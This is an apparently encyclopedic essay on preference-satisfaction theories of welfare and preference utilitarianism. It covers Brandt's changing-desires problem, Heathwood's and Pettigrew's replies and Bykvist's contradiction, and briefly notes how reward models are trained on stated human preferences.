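# Preference-satisfaction theories of value, the principle of utility, and learning human values from stated preferences

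## What the two doctrines say and why they were joined

A preference-satisfaction theory of value, also called the desire theory, is an account of welfare (also called "well-being" or "a person's good"), which is how well a life goes for the person living it. It holds that something is good for a person just when, and because, that person desires it. The principle of utility is the moral principle that people should bring about the greatest total welfare, counting each person's equally. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who first set the principle out clearly in the eighteenth century, took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain. During the twentieth century, many economists and philosophers kept Bentham's principle but replaced pleasure with the satisfaction of preferences, and the resulting view is called preference utilitarianism.

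The two doctrines fit together only if the satisfaction of desires comes in amounts that can be added across people. This is doubtful because desires change over a life, advertisers and others can manufacture them, some of them concern other people, and there is no obvious unit for comparing one person's with another's. People might also want different things if they thought harder. These doubts now matter in practice because developers train AI systems on what people say they prefer. Developers use people's comparisons of outputs to train a reward model that scores each output, then train another system to raise that score.

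### Desire and satisfaction

In this literature, to desire something is to want some state of affairs to be the case, and to have a preference is to want one state of affairs more than another. Most desire theorists agree that the stronger a desire is, the better it is for the person to have it satisfied and the worse to have it frustrated. They agree less on whether it matters how long the person has had the desire.

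In the preference theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whatever they feel or know. "Satisfaction" is the word most likely to mislead a newcomer, because it ordinarily means a feeling. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, gives the example of a parent who wants her children to prosper after her death. If they do, her desire is satisfied, though she feels nothing and never learns of it. Economists have sometimes confused the two senses and so taken the preference theory for a theory about a kind of pleasure, which Broome calls "a bad mistake".

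Satisfying a desire does not always seem to make a person better off. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip coming up. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. She got what she wanted but is no better off. The usual fix is to count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Heathwood is not fully convinced by this fix. A father may want to see top marks on his son's report card merely as a means to some further end, yet seeing them still seems good for him.

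### The three parts of the principle of utility

The principle of utility combines claims that a person could accept or reject separately. Sen and Williams (1982), in the introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, name three. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the people in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that the way to combine their welfare is to add it up. Consequentialism is the claim that the right action is the one with the best resulting state of affairs. For *n* people with welfare levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the goodness of a state of affairs is

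*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ,

and the right action is whichever available one makes *W* largest.

One can accept some of these parts without the others. Economists often use a rule, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, that judges actions by the welfare of the worst-off person. That rule keeps welfarism and consequentialism but drops the sum. Sen and Williams criticize the whole combination for discarding so much information. It reduces each person to a single number, and adding the numbers together then removes any record of whose they were. They compare this treatment of persons to the treatment of petrol tanks in a study of national petrol consumption.

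None of the three claims specifies what *w* is. Bentham took it to be pleasure, while preference utilitarians take it to be preference satisfaction and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

### Three meanings of "utility"

Arguments on this subject often go wrong by switching between senses of the word "utility". W. S. Jevons, who brought Bentham's ideas into economics in the 1870s, used it to mean happiness, the balance of pleasure over pain. Other writers use it to mean the degree to which a person's preferences are satisfied. Modern economists, as Harsanyi explains in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, usually treat a utility function merely as a convenient mathematical representation of preferences, a rule that assigns a higher number to whatever the person prefers. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ordering,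 and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well, so the large gap between 100 and 2 is no evidence that tea does her a great deal of good.

John Harsanyi, an economist and probably the most influential preference utilitarian, gives an example that shows the harm in sliding between senses of "utility". Some parents make great sacrifices for their children. In the thin sense they maximise their utility, since they do what they prefer and utility numbers only represent their preferences. If "utility" meant happiness, the same sentence would mean that the parents are really after their own happiness, which Harsanyi thinks absurd. Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, had already complained that economists used the word indifferently for satisfactions and for "desiredness". Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks philosophers should stop using it for a person's good at all, since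 they already have the words "good" and "wellbeing".

### Why economists and philosophers joined them

The desire theory existed long before it became popular. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires, and Henry Sidgwick examined the idea at length in *The Methods of Ethics* without accepting it. The theory gained acceptance among economists, partly because they needed something to measure.

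Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, a standard textbook of the early twentieth century, took utility to be "correlative to Desire or Want". Since nobody can measure a desire directly, Marshall used the price a person will pay to fulfil it. A. C. Pigou, his successor at Cambridge, adopted this measure but thought it worked only for small parts of a person's income. A man with £1,000 a year probably expects about twice as much satisfaction from a further £2 spent on one thing as from a further £1 spent on another, but nobody supposes that his whole income gives him only a thousand times the satisfaction of his last pound. Pigou also treated money as indirect evidence of satisfaction. What a man will pay indicates how strongly he desires a thing, which in turn indicates the satisfaction he expects. For Pigou, welfare was the satisfaction itself, a state of mind, and people are sometimes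 disappointed by the things they desired.

According to Heathwood, later economists stopped treating preference satisfaction as a sign of welfare and began to treat it as welfare itself. Harsanyi gives two reasons for the shift to preferences. It freed economists from an outdated psychology in which people pursue only pleasure, and it replaced something known by introspection with something others can observe in people's choices.

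Neither reason gives much support to the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Preferences are easier to observe than states of mind, but this is only a reason to use them as evidence of welfare, much as a thermometer reading is used as evidence of a fever. The failure of the old psychology shows only that people want things besides pleasure, and leaves open whether getting those things is good for them.

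Harsanyi's better argument starts from the observation that people want actual success, love and respect, and would not settle for the illusion of having them, even one they could never detect. The desire theory can explain what a deceived person is missing, because only actual love satisfies a desire for love. A theory on which only experiences matter has trouble explaining this.

The combination also has a moral appeal, which probably did more than anything else to persuade philosophers. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", as he put it in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. He allowed that people want things that are bad for them, but only in the sense that they would not want them if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, so no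 outside authority overrules the person's own standards. This is a welcome restraint on a doctrine that asks a legislator to maximise everybody's good, because the legislator has to start from what people want and may not substitute a private view of how they ought to live. By the early 1980s Richard Brandt, Peter Singer and R. M. Hare had all at some point defended accounts of this kind.

Sen and Williams were not persuaded, at least where economists define preference by choice. "Whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to someone who asks what to choose, but answering "whatever I would choose" when asked what is most valuable seems to leave the question without content. They add that respecting people's ability to choose is different from holding that whatever they choose is good for them. A government that respects people's autonomy could let them smoke and still think that smoking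 harms them.

That second point seems right, so preference autonomy cannot rest on respect alone. It also needs a claim about welfare, which desire theorists provide. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that leave her unimpressed and that she will never take an interest in. If a person's good must engage her in some such way, desire is the natural candidate for the link between them. This supports the desire theory but doesn't establish it, because a thing might have to appeal to a person to be good for her even if its appeal isn't what makes it good.

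### Ranking lives and counting satisfactions

The claim that the better life is the one that better satisfies a person's desires can mean two different things, which Heathwood (2011) separates in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*. On the ranking view, which he calls Life Preferentism, one life is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, as a whole, to the other. On the counting view, which he calls Desire Satisfactionism, one life is better than another if and only if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Her preference about the life as a whole has no special status on this view. Every desire she has in that life counts, weighted by intensity, including desires she does not have yet.

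Heathwood gives the example of a man who wants to go cycling and does not know that it is going to rain. On the simple ranking view, going is best for him because it is what he now most wants to do. The counting view implies that he is better off staying home, because once he is out in the rain he will strongly want to be somewhere else, and those frustrated desires outweigh the frustration of being at home and wishing for better weather. A defender of the ranking view can reach the same conclusion by appealing to what he would prefer if he knew the forecast. The counting view does not need this correction because it already counts his later desires.

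More information does not always make the ranking and counting views agree. A person may know vividly that going to the dentist would satisfy more of her desires in the long run and still prefer not to go today. Heathwood thinks this is possible even if it is irrational. Staying away is then better for her on the ranking view but worse on the counting view.

The ranking view is closer to Harsanyi's principle, because the person herself decides which life is better. But a ranking only puts lives in order, so it gives a preference utilitarian no quantities to add up. People's rankings of whole lives also change as they age, and Brandt came to think that changing desires were the fundamental difficulty for theories of this kind. The counting view does produce a sum, but the person no longer decides which life is better, and the view assumes that somebody can say how many desires a life contains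 and how intense each one is.

### The thing desired and the fact of getting it

A further choice, independent of this one, concerns what is good when a desire is satisfied. Suppose that Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner, and does. On the object interpretation, the good thing in her life is the meeting. Her desire explains why the meeting is good for her but is not part of the good. On the satisfaction interpretation, the good thing is the combination of her wanting to meet him and her meeting him. In *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996), Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation and Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation.

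The Evangeline example comes from Van Weelden (2018), *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*. Van Weelden grants that the two interpretations may agree exactly on how well off everyone is, but holds that the choice between them still matters because they differ on what is good for people and why. Evangeline cares about meeting Shatner, but she may be indifferent to the compound fact that she has a desire and that it is satisfied. If the compound is what is good for her, then something is good for her whether or not she cares about it, which the desire theory was supposed to rule out. Van Weelden concludes that only the object interpretation keeps what made the theory attractive.

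This is convincing as a point about Evangeline's own perspective. But Van Weelden also allows that a benevolent and impartial angel, looking on from outside, might well see the value in the compound. Anyone who adds up welfare across a population takes roughly the angel's view, from which satisfied desires look like units of the good. Because the compound has two components, one can make more of it either by giving Evangeline something she already wants or by giving her a new want along with its object.

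### What the principle of utility needs from a theory of welfare

Suppose a town can pay for either a dance class, which Ana prefers, or allotments, which Ben prefers. Their preferences determine which outcome is better for each of them, but not which outcome contains more welfare. More generally, Broome says that preferences determine whether one state of affairs is better for a person than another, but not how much better. To serve the principle of utility, a theory of welfare has to assign a definite quantity of welfare to each life.

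How definite a measure of satisfaction must be depends on its use. Pigou held that satisfactions can't be measured numerically, but that one can still say in principle that the gap between two of them is larger than the gap between two others. Such comparisons are enough for many purposes, but they don't establish a zero point. Pigou therefore accepted that, even in principle, there is no answer to whether a larger population with less satisfaction per person would have more total welfare.

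The quantities must also share a unit. A person's choices offer a test of which of her own satisfactions she expects to be greater. There is no such test between people, because nobody chooses between having her own satisfaction and having someone else's. Pigou presumed by analogy that similar goods yield similar satisfaction on average to the citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds. Robbins (1932) had argued nearly two decades earlier that such comparisons involve judgements of value and have no scientific standing. An economist who gives up these comparisons is left with only the Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. That principle does not rank the outcomes in the case of Ana and Ben.

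Finally, the quantity has to measure the person's good. Economists can derive numbers from a person's preferences among gambles, and Harsanyi used such numbers in a theorem supporting the principle of utility, but whether they measure welfare is still disputed. A quantity can have the right arithmetic and still fail to measure welfare. Willingness to pay, for example, has a zero and a unit that is the same for everyone, and anybody can add it up. But a rich man will pay far more than a poor man to be rid of an equally painful toothache.

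## Desires that change over time and between possible lives

Even if somebody could measure exactly how strongly a person wants each thing at each moment of her life, a preference utilitarian would still have to decide which moments count. People outgrow ambitions and drop hobbies, so an act that satisfies a person's desires in one year may frustrate her desires in another. In 1982 Richard Brandt, who had defended a desire theory a few years earlier, argued that no plausible rule identifies the act that best satisfies a person's desires. He thought utilitarians would do better to return to maximising happiness.

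### Brandt's birthday present

Brandt imagines a father choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle, which cost about the same, for his son's twentieth birthday a week away. The father knows every intrinsic desire the son has at every moment of his life, and how strong it is. Strength is measured in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are based on preferences among gambles. From age 6 to 18, the son's desire for a bicycle has strength 10 and his desire for a lexicon has strength 0. At 19 he takes up Greek, and his desire for the lexicon rises to 15 while his desire for the bicycle falls to 5. Some time after his twentieth birthday he loses interest in Greek, and his desire for the lexicon drops to 1 while his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

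Brandt does not do the arithmetic, but suppose the passion for Greek lasts through ages 19 and 20, the son's life ends with age 75, and each desire is counted once a year. Brandt's programme (a) adds up the strength of a desire over the whole life. The desire for the bicycle has strength 10 for 13 years and 5 for 57 years, which makes 415. The desire for the lexicon has strength 15 for 2 years and 1 for 55 years, which makes 85. Programme (b) leaves out all desires before the father's decision, and programme (c) leaves out those before the birthday. Since the two dates are only a week apart, both programmes give the bicycle about 280 and the lexicon about 70. Programme (d) uses the desires of a single moment, either the decision or the birthday.

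| Programme | Desires that count | Bicycle | Lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Those of every year of the son's life | 415 | 85 |
| (b) | Those from the decision onward | about 280 | about 70 |
| (c) | Those from the birthday onward | 280 | 70 |
| (d) | Those at the decision, or on the birthday | 5 | 15 |

Even with complete information about his son's desires, the father cannot tell which present satisfies them best until he has chosen a programme, and Brandt finds a problem with each programme.

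Brandt objects that programme (a) is artificial. He understands a desire as a disposition, not a feeling. Someone who wants a bicycle tends to act in ways that would get him one and to be pleased at news that one is coming, and he has these tendencies even while he is asleep or thinking about football. Programme (a) therefore adds to the bicycle's score for every year in which the son had this disposition, including years in which he hardly thought about bicycles. It also counts what he wanted at eight when deciding what he should receive at twenty. And adding the scores makes sense only if a 10 at age eight and a 15 at age twenty are on the same scale, which von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers do not guarantee. Brandt does grant, in favour of programme (a), that a gift seems better justified if the person is glad of it for five years than if he is glad of it for a day.

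Programmes (b) and (c) exclude past desires, which fits the way people usually deliberate. Brandt thinks it would be strange for a man to decide what to do for himself partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. But a desire theorist has trouble explaining why past desires shouldn't count. If welfare were happiness, the explanation would be simple, because nothing anyone does now can change how happy a person was last year. A desire, though, is satisfied when the desired event happens, so an event today can satisfy a desire someone had thirty years ago.

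Brandt credits Derek Parfit and James Griffin with a case in which past desires seem to matter. A convinced sceptic who rebelled against a religious upbringing spends most of his life wanting nobody to call a priest when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. Programmes (b), (c) and (d) all imply that sending for the priest is better for him. Programme (a) presumably implies the opposite, since his decades of opposition outweigh a few last hours of wanting a priest. Many people are uneasy about both answers. Brandt mentions that one could disregard the deathbed request as not "ideal", meaning that the man would not make it if he were thinking properly. But this only works if the request came from fear rather than a change of mind.

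Programme (d) avoids adding up desires, but it ignores the future as well as the past. Suppose that someone badly wants an expensive wedding, both when she plans it and on the day, then spends years wishing that the money had gone on something durable. Programme (d) implies that the wedding was the right choice, however long she regrets it. Counting only the desires a person has at the last moment of life is no better. A man might have something he likes very much for decades and then, near the end, wish intensely that he had lived a spartan life of pure intellectual achievement. Brandt doubts that it was a mistake to give him what he liked.

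It is also unclear when the event takes place, since the son wants to own the lexicon and look words up in it, not just unwrap it. Brandt suggests that the relevant "moment" may have to cover the whole period of ownership, with the desire's strength averaged over that period. If the son keeps his present until the end of his life, the averages are 5 for the bicycle and 1.25 for the lexicon, so programme (d) now favours the bicycle too.

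Brandt expected most people to sympathise with the version of (d) that uses the son's desires at the time of the decision, because the father then adopts his son's priorities. This seems right as advice about presents, but as an account of welfare it only passes the difficulty from the father to the son. If one of the son's desires is to satisfy his desires as much as possible over his life, he has to choose a programme himself before he has any priorities for his father to adopt.

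### Why Brandt thought happiness avoids the problem

Brandt's definition of enjoyment is that a person enjoys an experience if and only if the experience itself makes him want to continue it for its own sake. How pleasant it is depends on how strong that wanting is at the time. To compare two acts A and B, one works out how happy the person would be at each later moment under each act, writes these as *h*_A(*t*) and *h*_B(*t*), and adds up the differences:

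∫ [*h*_A(*t*) − *h*_B(*t*)] d*t*, from now until the end of the person's life.

If the result is positive, A is better for the person. Nobody could do this precisely, but Brandt claims only that the comparison makes sense in principle.

Changing desires cause no trouble here because the wanting that makes a moment pleasant occurs at that same moment. If the son has lost interest in Greek by forty, the lexicon gives him little enjoyment then. There is no need to weigh his passion at twenty against his indifference at forty to determine the value of a single event. Later regret counts only to the extent that it is unpleasant to feel, so someone who never feels it is no worse off.

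A desire theorist might object that Brandt has defined pleasure in terms of wanting and so has proposed another desire theory. Brandt answers that his theory assigns value to the experience, while the person wants the experience to continue. He admits that this is a fine distinction and does not rely on it. The important difference is that his theory counts only wants directed at what the person is experiencing at the time.

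That restriction has a drawback. Many people were drawn to the desire theory because it explains what is missing from the life of someone who is happily deceived, and Brandt sees the appeal himself. He describes a man who enjoys a conversation because he wrongly believes that the other person likes and respects him. Brandt says that anyone moved by the example could distinguish actual enjoyments from ideal ones and treat the happiness theory as a first approximation. But then the theory depends on what the man would feel if he knew the truth, and it loses some of the simplicity that was its main advantage.

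Maximising happiness would also often mean overriding what people want. Brandt points out that people acquire some of their strongest desires from their parents and culture, without ever having enjoyed what they desire. A boy who hears his parents pity the neighbours because their son repairs motorcycles may grow up determined to avoid such work, and so miss the career that would have made him happy. He might even know this and still prefer success. A utilitarian who followed Brandt would have to say that he is worse off for getting what he prefers. Brandt's argument gives a good reason to think that happiness has a total over a life and that desire satisfaction, as he describes it, does not, but it doesn't show that a person's welfare is their total happiness.

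### Counting desires only while people have them

One reply to Brandt, proposed by Heathwood (2006) in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, is that a desire should count only if the person has it when its object obtains. Suppose a man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before it his taste changes to easy listening. It would be odd to insist on rock and roll because he used to want it. Consulting only his present desires doesn't work either. If he wants pushpin (a children's game) today but will want poetry every remaining day of his life, a permanent supply of pushpin is a poor gift. Heathwood's rule gives the sensible answer in both cases.

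The rule also explains better than Brandt's programmes why past desires don't count. When the son was ten, he presumably wanted a bicycle at ten, and no present bought ten years later can give him that. At each age from 20 to 75 he wants to have the thing at that age, and the father can arrange this. Adding up these later desires gives the bicycle 280 and the lexicon 70, the same totals as under programme (c), but the rule also provides a reason for starting at the birthday.

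This explanation does not extend to the sceptic. At forty he wanted to have no priest at his deathbed, and his family could still give him that. Heathwood's rule disregards the desire anyway, because he no longer has it when he is dying. The rule also implies that a parent gains nothing when her children prosper after her death, although the desire theory had seemed well suited to explaining how she could. A defender can accept both results, but they show that the rule is an addition to the idea that people are better off when they get what they want.

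Heathwood concedes that the rule is "less than perfectly clear" for desires about the past or the future, such as a wish today for something to happen next year. Other desire theorists treat these cases as an open question. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* is about whether and when a person benefits from getting something she wanted only at some other time.

The theory Heathwood prefers avoids the unclarity by changing what counts as satisfaction. A person benefits whenever she has an intrinsic desire and believes at the same time that its object obtains, and the amount of benefit equals the desire's strength. Each belief that a desire has been frustrated reduces her welfare in the same way, and the welfare in a life is the sum. On this theory, while the man wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday, it was good for him to believe that he would get it. Once his taste has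 changed, it is good for him to believe that there will be easy listening. No question of dates arises, because the desire and the belief always occur together.

But the desired event no longer has to happen for someone to benefit. A man who wrongly believes that his friends love him gains as much as one who is right. Heathwood argues that pleasure is this believed satisfaction of desire, and that the best versions of the desire theory and hedonism are therefore the same theory. The reply that handles time most cleanly is therefore close to the happiness theory that Brandt recommended, and it has the same difficulty with deception.

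### Giving weight to how long a desire lasts

Heathwood's rule ignores how long a person has had a desire, which many people care about. A woman walking past a bakery may want a cake very badly for ten minutes, and for thirty years she may have wanted, less intensely, to see her home village again. If the value of fulfilling a desire depends on its strength at that moment, the cake could do her more good than the visit. *Well-being and the problem of unstable desires* argues that such a theory misjudges fleeting, long-standing and fluctuating desires. It proposes that the value of satisfying a desire should depend on both its average strength and how long the person has it. Fehige and Wessels also give weight to strength and duration.

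The simplest way to combine strength and duration is to multiply average strength by length of time. This gives the sum of the strengths over all the years, which is Brandt's programme (a), with 415 for the bicycle and 85 for the lexicon. Counting only the years up to the birthday gives 135 for the bicycle and 15 for the lexicon. Either way, a young man who is absorbed in Greek gets a bicycle, largely because he wanted one as a boy. A theorist could avoid this by making duration count for less than strength, so that doubling the length of a desire did not double its value. The theorist would then have to say how much less, and it is hard to see what fact about the son would determine the answer.

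Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, raises a related objection to averaging. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then, without coercion or manipulation, comes to have a banker's preferences, which he keeps for ten. If his welfare depends on an average of all these preferences, weighted by time, then evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off even as a banker, although he now sees no value in them. This is a serious problem for any rule that gives preferences more weight the longer they were held. Lifelong commitments seem to deserve extra weight while a person still has them, but after he has given them up, how long he held them is a much weaker reason to act on them.

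### Stable desires and changing selves

Brandt himself offered desire theorists a more modest position, which applies the theory only where the relevant desires are roughly stable. He thought they might reasonably argue that these cases are the most common and the most important. Voorhoeve's work suggests that stable cases are more common than they look. For example, a woman who cares only about pleasure might plan a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, then lose her taste for fish and come to prefer steak before the day. Her preferences about food have changed, but she still prefers whatever gives her more pleasure, and that preference ranks every combination of dinner and taste. Difficulty would arise only if what she ultimately cares about changed.

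This may be good enough for choosing presents, but it is less satisfactory for a theory of welfare meant to serve the principle of utility, which requires adding up everyone's welfare. If some people's welfare is undefined whenever their basic preferences change, the total for any population that includes them is undefined too. Many of the most important choices in a person's life, such as taking up a career or having a child, are also likely to change what that person cares about.

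Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out to cover these choices. He treats a person as something like a committee, whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function *U*ᵢ, which measures how much that self values each outcome, and the person decides using a weighted average:

*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + αₙ*U*ₙ,

where the weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. The person then chooses the act with the highest expected value of *U*, given what she now believes about how things will turn out. Pettigrew assumes that all the selves' utilities can go on one scale, and he defends this assumption at length.

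The result in Brandt's example depends on how much weight the son's desires get at each age. We can divide him into three selves: the boy up to 18, the student of 19 and 20, and the man after that. The boy prefers the bicycle by 10, the student prefers the lexicon by 10, and the man prefers the bicycle by 4. With equal weights, the bicycle wins. If the boy gets no weight, the lexicon wins when the student gets more than two sevenths of the weight.

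Pettigrew rejects Brandt's suggestion that past desires should never count, but he doesn't think the deathbed case refutes it. On Brandt's own solution, the dying man's earlier values get no weight because they are past, and his request for a priest gets none because it is not ideal. Pettigrew objects that this leaves no self whose values count, so any choice is as good as any other. He thinks the man's values probably never changed. On this reading, the man is still an atheist who values facing death without religion, and terror is tempting him to act against what he values, much as someone who cares about their health may reach for another chocolate.

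He compares the sceptic with Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican when she believes she has many years to live. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so much that she converts. She is in a car accident on the way home, and on her deathbed she asks for a priest. Few people would want to refuse her, though her atheism may have been as long and as sincere as the sceptic's. The comparison suggests that people are uneasy about the sceptic mostly because they doubt what he really wants at the end.

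Pettigrew thinks that past values count for a different reason. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now wants to study particle physics at a university that would not have admitted her without that work. Pettigrew compares her earlier selves to a grandmother who made sacrifices for a grandchild's education. The grandchild can reasonably take the grandmother's wishes into account after her death, and Blandine can reasonably give some weight to her earlier wish for a career in music. He also argues that someone who has justly benefited from such sacrifices may be obliged to give some weight to the wishes of whoever made them.

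This is plausible, but it is an argument about gratitude and doesn't show that joining a band would make Blandine's life go better for her. Pettigrew also says that rationality puts few constraints on the weights, and that the constraints he does accept are closer to moral ones. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore gives little guidance. For example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to commission portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to the selves who are psychologically closest to the present one, which favours the charity. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later. In her case, the same weighting favours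 committing the money to portraits. Burri thinks that she could reasonably give more weight to her later, more generous values, but the theory allows her to do either.

This freedom may not be a defect for someone making her own decision, since it may be up to her how far to identify with the person she used to be. But a utilitarian adding up welfare needs to know how much better off the son would be with the bicycle, and Pettigrew's formula gives a different number for every choice of weights.

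### Bykvist's contradiction

These replies all deal with conflicts between times in one life, but desires can also differ between the lives a person might lead. A philosopher choosing between a post at Oxford and a career in Sweden as a folk fiddler may know that she will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. Someone deciding whether to marry may know that she will prefer whichever option she rejects. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what it would be prudent to do in the marriage case. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) shows that two principles that look natural for a desire theorist contradict each other in cases of this general kind.

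Bykvist removes Brandt's problem by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. He also considers only attitudes to a life as a whole. These can be positive, negative or neutral, and he says that a person "favours" a life if her attitude to it is positive. Favouring something is more than preferring it to its absence. Most people would rather not have a headache, but they don't feel positively about every hour without one, and it would be odd to call each such hour a positive good in their lives.

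Picture a woman who can stay in her home town (life 1) or emigrate (life 2). If she stays, she will be neutral about her life there and will dislike the idea of living abroad. If she emigrates, she will become a more enthusiastic person who feels warmly about both lives, though slightly more warmly about the one at home. The numbers in Bykvist's grid fit this story:

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
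|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The two principles are:

- **World-Bound Well-Being.** A life is good for a person if and only if she favours it when she leads it.
- **Dominance.** If a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then the first life is better for her than the second.

World-Bound Well-Being expresses the thought that a good life must appeal to the person living it. Dominance expresses the thought that a person's preferences determine which life is better for her, and it is cautious, because it applies only when her preference between the two lives stays the same. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

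1. If she leads life 1, her attitude to it is 0, so she does not favour it. By World-Bound Well-Being, life 1 is not good for her.
2. If she leads life 2, her attitude to it is 6, so she favours it. By World-Bound Well-Being, life 2 is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than a life that is. So life 1 is not better for her than life 2.
4. If she leads life 1 she prefers life 1, since 0 is greater than −2. If she leads life 2 she also prefers life 1, since 8 is greater than 6. By Dominance, life 1 is better for her than life 2.

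Steps 3 and 4 cannot both be true. The proof uses only the sign of each number and the order of the numbers within each row, so multiplying the whole bottom row by ten, or by a tenth, would not affect it. The contradiction therefore remains even if the feelings of the woman who stays are not comparable in strength with those of the woman who emigrates.

### Why more information need not help

A natural response is that the woman doesn't know enough, and that if she fully understood both lives, including how each would change her, her attitudes might be the same whichever she led. Bykvist agrees that this sometimes happens. For example, a bachelor may want to be married only on the condition that he would still want it once married. When he learns that he wouldn't, his desire disappears and so does the conflict.

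Other desires do not depend on their own persistence. Someone who wants to be honest usually wants to be honest even in a future where she no longer cares about honesty. Someone whose religion teaches that marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not he would enjoy it. People with ideals like these can know exactly how a different life would change their attitudes and still keep their current ones. Their different possible selves could therefore agree about every fact but disagree about which life to want. Heathwood likewise argues that a fully informed person can change her intrinsic desires over time without being incoherent.

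One could guarantee agreement by defining an ideal desire as a desire for whatever is objectively worth having. Bykvist replies that a person's good would then consist in having what is objectively desirable, and desires would play no part in explaining why it is good for them.

He also considers letting the woman's actual preferences decide, but those depend on which life she leads. The philosopher's life is then best for her only if she becomes a philosopher, and likewise for the fiddler's. This is useless to someone still deciding, because she would have to know what she will choose before she could work out what she ought to choose.

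### What Bykvist gives up

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance. On his view, we compare two lives by comparing the attitudes the person would have to each if she were leading it. These attitudes lie on the diagonal of the grid, 0 for life 1 and 6 for life 2, so the woman is better off emigrating. She will then prefer the life at home for as long as she lives, but it would still have been worse for her, because her attitude to a life she is not leading makes no difference to how good that life is for her. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible, and Bykvist thinks Bricker was suggesting a principle similar to his own.

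The emigrant's attitude of 6 is toward her life abroad as a whole, including any regret it contains. Subtracting more for the regret would count it twice.

Giving up Dominance is a large concession for anyone attracted to the ranking view of welfare, on which the better life is the one the person prefers. The woman prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, yet Bykvist holds that life 2 is better for her. He has two good arguments for making this concession. One concerns a person who would detest both lives equally if she led life 1 and love both equally if she led life 2. She is indifferent between them in either case, so a theory based only on her comparisons would have to rate the lives as equally good, even though she would hate leading life 1 and love leading life 2.

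His other argument is more damaging, at least for a utilitarian. Let there be three possible lives, and let the person's preferences be as follows:

- If she leads life 1, she prefers life 3 to life 1 and life 1 to life 2.
- If she leads life 2, she prefers life 1 to life 2 and life 2 to life 3.
- If she leads life 3, she prefers life 2 to life 3 and life 3 to life 1.

She prefers life 1 to life 2 whichever of the two she leads, so Dominance implies that life 1 is better than life 2. By the same reasoning, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1. Her preferences within each life are consistent, but the resulting ranking of the three lives is circular. Numbers can't represent this ranking, because if one number is greater than a second and the second is greater than a third, the third can't be greater than the first. A utilitarian who accepted Dominance would therefore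 have no welfare level to include in the sum for this person.

Comparing lives along the diagonal gives each life a definite place, but unlike the proof of the contradiction, it requires comparing the attitudes of different possible selves. This is easy when one attitude is positive and the other is neutral or negative. If the woman would favour both lives when she led them, we have to judge whether one possible self favours her life more strongly than the other favours hers. Bykvist thinks people make such judgements all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that one could measure a favourable attitude by how far a person prefers the thing to something she is indifferent about. This still doesn't provide a common unit for the two possible selves' preferences.

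Voorhoeve uses the case of Paul, the artist who might become a banker, to show a further problem. He places Paul's preferences on a scale from 0, for the possibility Paul considers worst, to 1, for the one he considers best. With his artist's preferences, Paul rates being a struggling artist at 0.8, which means he is indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best possibility and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He rates being a successful banker with a banker's preferences at only 0.3. If he became that banker, however, he would rate the same life at 1.

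If each life is judged by the preferences Paul would have in it, he would be better off as a banker, with a score of 1 rather than 0.8. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores Paul's present concern about what kind of person he will be. Part of being committed to art is wanting to go on appreciating it. Judging both lives by Paul's present preferences is no better, because his life would still score 0.3 once he had become a contented banker. Turning him back into a struggling artist would then count as a benefit, against everything he believed by that point about his own good. Voorhoeve thinks that no compromise between the two methods escapes both objections. He proposes measuring welfare instead by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and the ability to develop the tastes one wants to have.

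A desire theorist who agrees with Bykvist can reply that Paul's present attachment to art belongs to a life he may not go on to lead, so it has no bearing on how good the banker's life would be for him. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a patron who wanted to benefit Paul would do more for him by paying for business school, if that would turn him into the banker, than by paying his studio rent.

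## Satisfying desires by changing them

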